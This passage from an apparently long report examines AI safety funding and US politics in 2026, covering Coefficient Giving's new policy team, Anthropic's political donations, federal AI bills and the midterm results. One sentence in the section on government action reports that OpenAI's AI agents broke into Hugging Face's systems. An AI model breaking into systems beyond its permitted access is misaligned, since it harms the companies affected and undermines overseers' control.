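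Secrecy is not much safer, however. Within a few months, reporters found the people who had incorporated Humans First, and the group's failure to name them on its website became part of the accusation. If the group had named its founders and lender when it launched, Schachtel would have had the same facts, but they would have been less surprising.

Voluntary disclosure also puts the more open side at a disadvantage. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes "dark money" groups as those that spend on elections without revealing where the money came from. The Bull Moose Project uses the term against AI safety donors, but it is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can generally keep its donors' names private under US law. A law requiring every group that campaigns on AI policy to name its large donors and lenders would apply to both sides.

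Even complete disclosure could not prove a donor's motives. The most convincing sign of a conservative grantee's independence would be a renewed grant after a serious public dispute with Coefficient Giving over AI policy. Outsiders could recognize this only if the grant were also public.

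## New leadership, rival donors and influence in both parties, 2026

Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney in July 2026 to build a new US AI policy team whose stated goals include forming coalitions across party lines. By then other donors, including the AI company Anthropic, were spending heavily on the same goal. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI, but a Republican president will still be able to veto whatever they pass.

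### Watney's appointment

Watney is the organization's first managing director of public policy. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), he oversees US AI policy, government relations, and the Abundance and Growth Fund, which supports work on economic growth and scientific progress. Before joining, he managed work on AI, scientific institutions and high-skilled immigration at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a grantee he co-founded in 2022.

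Watney's earlier jobs were on both sides of the political center. He directed innovation policy at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to moderate Democrats. Before that he held fellowships at two free-market organizations, as a technology fellow at the R Street Institute and a graduate fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. Luke Muehlhauser said in 2024 that most people in AI policy had more contacts on the left, so Watney's contacts are probably unusual. But they are likely to be strongest among libertarians, and the conservatives who mattered most in the 2025 fight over state AI laws were populists.

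Watney said the job "takes a rare balance of ambition and pluralism". He didn't define pluralism, but he had called for institutions across the political spectrum in his essay on policy. Coefficient Giving's *Multiple roles, U.S. AI Policy and Public Policy*, a job advertisement for his team, mentions "durable cross-partisan coalitions". The organization could pursue such coalitions just by giving more to the nonpartisan groups it already supports. Pluralism in Watney's sense would also require grants to groups that disagree with one another, and sometimes with him.

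Muehlhauser, who had run the US portfolio, helped recruit Watney to take it over. Muehlhauser's team, now called AI Governance and International Policy, may still make some US grants, but Coefficient Giving hopes Watney will eventually handle all of them. Under the new structure, Watney's staff can recommend a conservative group, but Good Ventures or another donor still has to agree to fund it.

According to the job advertisement, new AI policy grantmakers were expected to allocate tens of millions of dollars a year, and sometimes much more. Even $10 million would be about ten times what Open Philanthropy gave the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), its only right-of-center AI grantee.

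Watney's team does not appear to have announced a grant or a call for proposals by early December. An earlier AI governance call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, closed on January 25, months before he arrived. Five months is a short time to hire staff and investigate grants, so the lack of announcements is weak evidence of what he intends.

Calls for proposals may also become less important. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient Giving's AI teams, staff said they had closed one call to spend more time finding founders for work that nobody had proposed. This could help them find groups to fund on the right, where Muehlhauser had complained of too few good applicants. But it depends on staff knowing whom to approach, and Oliver Habryka had doubted that they did.

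### Anthropic and Public First Action

Anthropic gave the advocacy group Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) describes it as a nonpartisan group that works with Republicans, Democrats and independents. The group may not use either donation to influence an election. Anthropic wants governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine violators, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe.

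In July, Public First Action also announced a $15 million project to support Republican lawmakers who had backed AI safeguards. The Washington Examiner's *AI safety group launches $15 million campaign for Republicans* reports that the project began with more than $7 million in advertising. The ads featured Representative Byron Donalds and Senators Josh Hawley, Tom Cotton and Ashley Moody.

The project's budget was about 15 times FAI's total from Open Philanthropy, but much of it paid for ads promoting politicians who already supported safeguards. Such ads may show other Republicans that they can support safeguards without losing their voters. Unlike the ads, a think tank can answer Republican aides' questions about the wording of bills for years.

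Public First Action also has closer ties to Coefficient Giving's network than its donors suggest. Brad Carson, who speaks for Public First, also leads Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an Open Philanthropy grantee. Anthropic's money does not protect a conservative group from suspicion either. Curi (2026) reports in *AI safety money floods into political races* that Trump's allies had begun a new campaign against Anthropic and safety advocates connected to effective altruism. A Republican who distrusts Dustin Moskovitz's money may distrust Anthropic's just as much, and the company has a commercial interest in the rules.

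### Individual donors and the money still to come

By mid-October, AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races, according to Curi. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and at Redwood Research, a safety organization that Coefficient Giving funds. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency investment fund, gave to candidates in both parties who seemed open to taking AI risks seriously. He wanted to stop industry money from frightening politicians into silence.

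AI developers and major AI donors gave more than $180 million to super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that do not disclose their donors, according to the Campaign Legal Center. The total includes gifts from both Anthropic and its opponents. Much of the industry's money remained unspent. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million by November 6, including $44.4 million by groups that favored regulation.

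Far more money may follow Anthropic's stock market listing on November 19, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares, which would be worth $75 billion at that valuation. Its co-founders have also made their own pledges.

Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. That projection covers all causes. It depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Coefficient Giving itself was on track to give away $2 billion in 2026 (Smith, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

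These donors could reduce Good Ventures' share of the field's funding and make Coefficient Giving's advice more important. Its staff wrote in the recruiting post that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that very few people could vet projects for them. If some of the new donors are Republicans, Watney's team could refer conservative groups to them without needing Moskovitz's approval. But most of this money did not arrive in time to affect the year's politics.

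### Leicht's case for more kinds of advocacy group

In *The Flood*, a summer 2026 essay, Anton Leicht argues that the new donors will find too few groups worth funding. Washington had only a handful of AI safety advocacy organizations, and most used similar tactics. He thinks money that goes to a few similar groups mainly provokes opponents to spend more.

His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill of nearly 300 pages. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released it in June. It would have turned the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI into federal law, made them easier to enforce, and strengthened CAISI, the federal testing office. In return, companies would have gained preemption of many state AI laws, lasting three years according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

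Leicht thought the safety gains were real and the trade was at least worth debating. Prominent safety groups forcefully rejected the trade. ARI ran ads against Trahan, including one that ended with images of a candlelight vigil for dead children.

He did not consider this foolish. ARI and its allies expected better terms if they waited. They also depended on the broad alliance that had defeated the 2025 moratorium. Its child-safety groups, unions and right-wing populists would not have given up state laws in exchange for narrow rules on advanced models. But nearly all the established safety groups had made the same bet. A politician who cared about catastrophic risk and would accept preemption had little support from the movement and could expect attack ads.

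Leicht therefore wants separate groups for different political camps. A presidential candidate on the unorthodox right might listen to a donor who worries about AI, but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A pro-technology moderate might accept narrow safety rules but avoid the usual advocates of regulation.

Leicht also takes seriously the case for concentrating money. Democrats will probably drive technology regulation, and they can't easily win against labor unions, child-safety groups and public opinion. A single well-funded coalition could help them pass a bill. He replies that once a group has a convincing message and a few political champions, more money adds little, and that the same money would do more in a camp without such a group.

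Leicht advises established philanthropies to find founders and test messages before the new donors arrive, much as Watney's team says it will. He warns that experienced political operatives won't take tactical orders from safety funders. A funder that wants credible allies has to accept that it can't control them. This advice is hard for Good Ventures to follow, since Moskovitz said in 2024 that he felt responsible for what his grantees did later.

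Events since then have partly supported ARI's strategy. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not override stronger state laws. Waiting brought better terms, as ARI had predicted. However, Obernolte, who co-led the original bill, had not formally joined the new version, although he and Trahan were still talking.

This is the best evidence that a Coefficient Giving grantee affected a federal bill in 2026, because ARI had campaigned on preemption and targeted Trahan in particular. But the Democratic victory also made her less dependent on Republicans who wanted preemption, and that probably mattered more. ARI was also by then connected to a network with $40 million from Anthropic, so its success can't be credited to Open Philanthropy's earlier $3 million grant alone.

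### Access to each party

In early December, Transformer, a publication that Coefficient Giving funds, ran one article by Trahan, a Democrat, and another by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to pass safeguards. Moran urged Republicans to answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. This access is real but modest, since a politician gives up little by writing an article.

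Hearings that week showed that both parties are now interested in chip smuggling, one of the subjects the grantees study. House and Senate members questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known about it. Brian Mast, a Republican, accused him of "very willful blindness". The scandal itself still best explains the hearings, but researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had studied chip smuggling for years and could advise committees that wanted help.

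The known Horizon placements in Republican offices predate 2026, so they aren't evidence of who advised the sponsors of that year's bills. Some of the relationships will end in January because Republicans lost more than 40 House seats.

### Republican support for federal bills

Congress considered many AI bills in 2026 but passed no major one on catastrophic risk. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by September 17. One of them would have required developers of advanced AI to be transparent, report incidents and undergo outside audits.

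Gold (2026) reports in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties were also preparing an AI safety bill. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill. The two had worked together on licensing since 2023, so neither Public First's ads nor the new donors can explain Hawley's interest. It is still not public how much Blumenthal's Horizon fellow contributed.

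By December there were three serious proposals for a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department. Each would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan (Democrat) | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Independent organizations | Government approval before any release |
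| SAFE AI Act, draft | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside companies | Possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

The SAFE AI Act is the strictest of the three and the only one with a Republican sponsor. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It would also allow CAISI to require human oversight of AI research, which could amount to a ban on fully automating it. Maloy, a Republican, supports these strong rules, but it is unclear whether many others in the party will.

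Several Open Philanthropy grantees had asked for parts of these proposals. IFP, IAPS and ARI all wanted a federal office to test advanced models, and Jeff Alstott of RAND had circulated a licensing plan in 2023. The grantees may have influenced what the sponsors put in their bills, but public opinion better explains why so many lawmakers acted in 2026. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which 17% of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI was almost certain to destroy humanity. Sixty percent of the electorate believed AI executives were telling the truth about real dangers.

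Maloy, a Republican lawmaker, did not need a conservative think tank to learn that voters were afraid, but one might have helped produce a workable bill in response that other Republicans could support. No grantee has publicly shown that it persuaded Maloy.

### What governments actually did

President Trump was hostile to warnings about AI, and in September he called opposition to AI and data centers a "SICK conspiracy", but his administration took some of the strongest action of the year. The White House's Super Intelligence Force first met in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that the force commissioned a study of risks from cyberattacks, biology and loss of control over models. It also assigned an official to set up a way to report incidents. By December it had given developers of the most advanced models until the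 end of the month to hire outside safety auditors.

This is closer to a policy outcome than anything the funded groups achieved under Republicans in 2025. The audits will matter only if the auditors can find problems and the government acts on them. Grantees had long wanted outside scrutiny of AI companies, but the force began work after a series of alarming incidents and calls from the heads of the major AI companies for a slowdown and federal legislation. Those events and public concern probably explain the force better than any think tank's advice does.

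Coefficient Giving helped supply the expertise that audits require. After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI hired two outside organizations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which relied on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan. In this case, funding technical research may have done more for oversight than funding a policy group could have.

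Several states had also passed laws requiring AI developers to be more transparent. Anthropic supported these laws, as did many state politicians who had their own reasons to regulate. ARI's strongest claim to some credit is that it took part in the 2025 campaign that kept Congress from overriding such laws.

Local voters were harsher on the industry, opposing data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures by Gage's count. Public opinion explains this result, which runs against the faster construction that IFP, CNAS and ARI had wanted.

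### The midterm results

According to Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, the Democrats flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats, including one in Kansas, where they had last won a Senate race in 1932. AI was prominent in the campaign, and in an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But voters can care about an issue without changing their vote over it, and Hashim concluded that AI had not decided most people's choices.

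The results for Public First's candidates support him. Its network backed Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another. All four Democrats Gage names won, but only one of the five Republicans did, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. If the network's money had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better, so the national swing against their party is a simpler explanation.

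Leading the Future, a super PAC with money from OpenAI's president and venture capitalists, lost all three competitive general-election races it entered. These losses may make politicians less afraid to oppose the industry, even though the electoral swing probably decided those races too.

Coefficient Giving's charitable grantees cannot campaign for candidates, so they deserve little credit for the Democratic majority. They could still benefit from it, because Democrats already knew many of these groups and will need detailed proposals when they start writing laws.

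### Conservative grantees after the Democratic victory

From January 2027, Democrats will control committees and decide which bills reach the floor. They will be able to investigate the administration without Republican help and use their Senate majority to block Trump's nominees. A conservative group whose main strength was access to Republican committee chairs will therefore lose some of its value.

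The arithmetic on legislation is different. These figures assume that Democrats hold 56 Senate seats and that every Democrat supports the bill.

| Goal | Republican senators needed in 2026 | Republican senators needed in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| End a filibuster | 13 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 20 | 11 |

Persuading four Republican senators would not have been nearly enough to pass a bill in 2026, when Republican leaders also controlled the schedule. In 2027, four could be enough to send a bill to the president. Hashim expects them to be easy to find because the defeat will encourage Republicans to defy Trump. If so, a conservative grantee might add little in the Senate and be useful mainly for persuading the White House.

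Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Even if Democrats end up with 261 House seats, the highest estimate, overriding it would require at least 29 House Republicans. Persuading Trump to sign a bill would be much easier. Hashim thinks he might, since AI companies are softening their opposition and his advisers' approach has just failed at the polls. The MONITOR Act would also, in effect, write his administration's current practice into law.

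A conservative adviser who worked for Trump could make that argument more credibly than a nonpartisan institute with Democratic donors. FAI employs such people, including Dean Ball. Hashim expects a strong bill to pass in the first few months of 2027, and a new group would struggle to build the same relationships by then.

New conservative groups could matter more after a law passes. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after signing. If Trump signed it in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, two months before the presidential election, and his successor would do most of the enforcement. A Republican successor who saw the law as a Democratic project could leave its evaluators without staff or ask Congress to repeal it. Conservative experts who had helped design the law would have a better chance of convincing that president to keep it.
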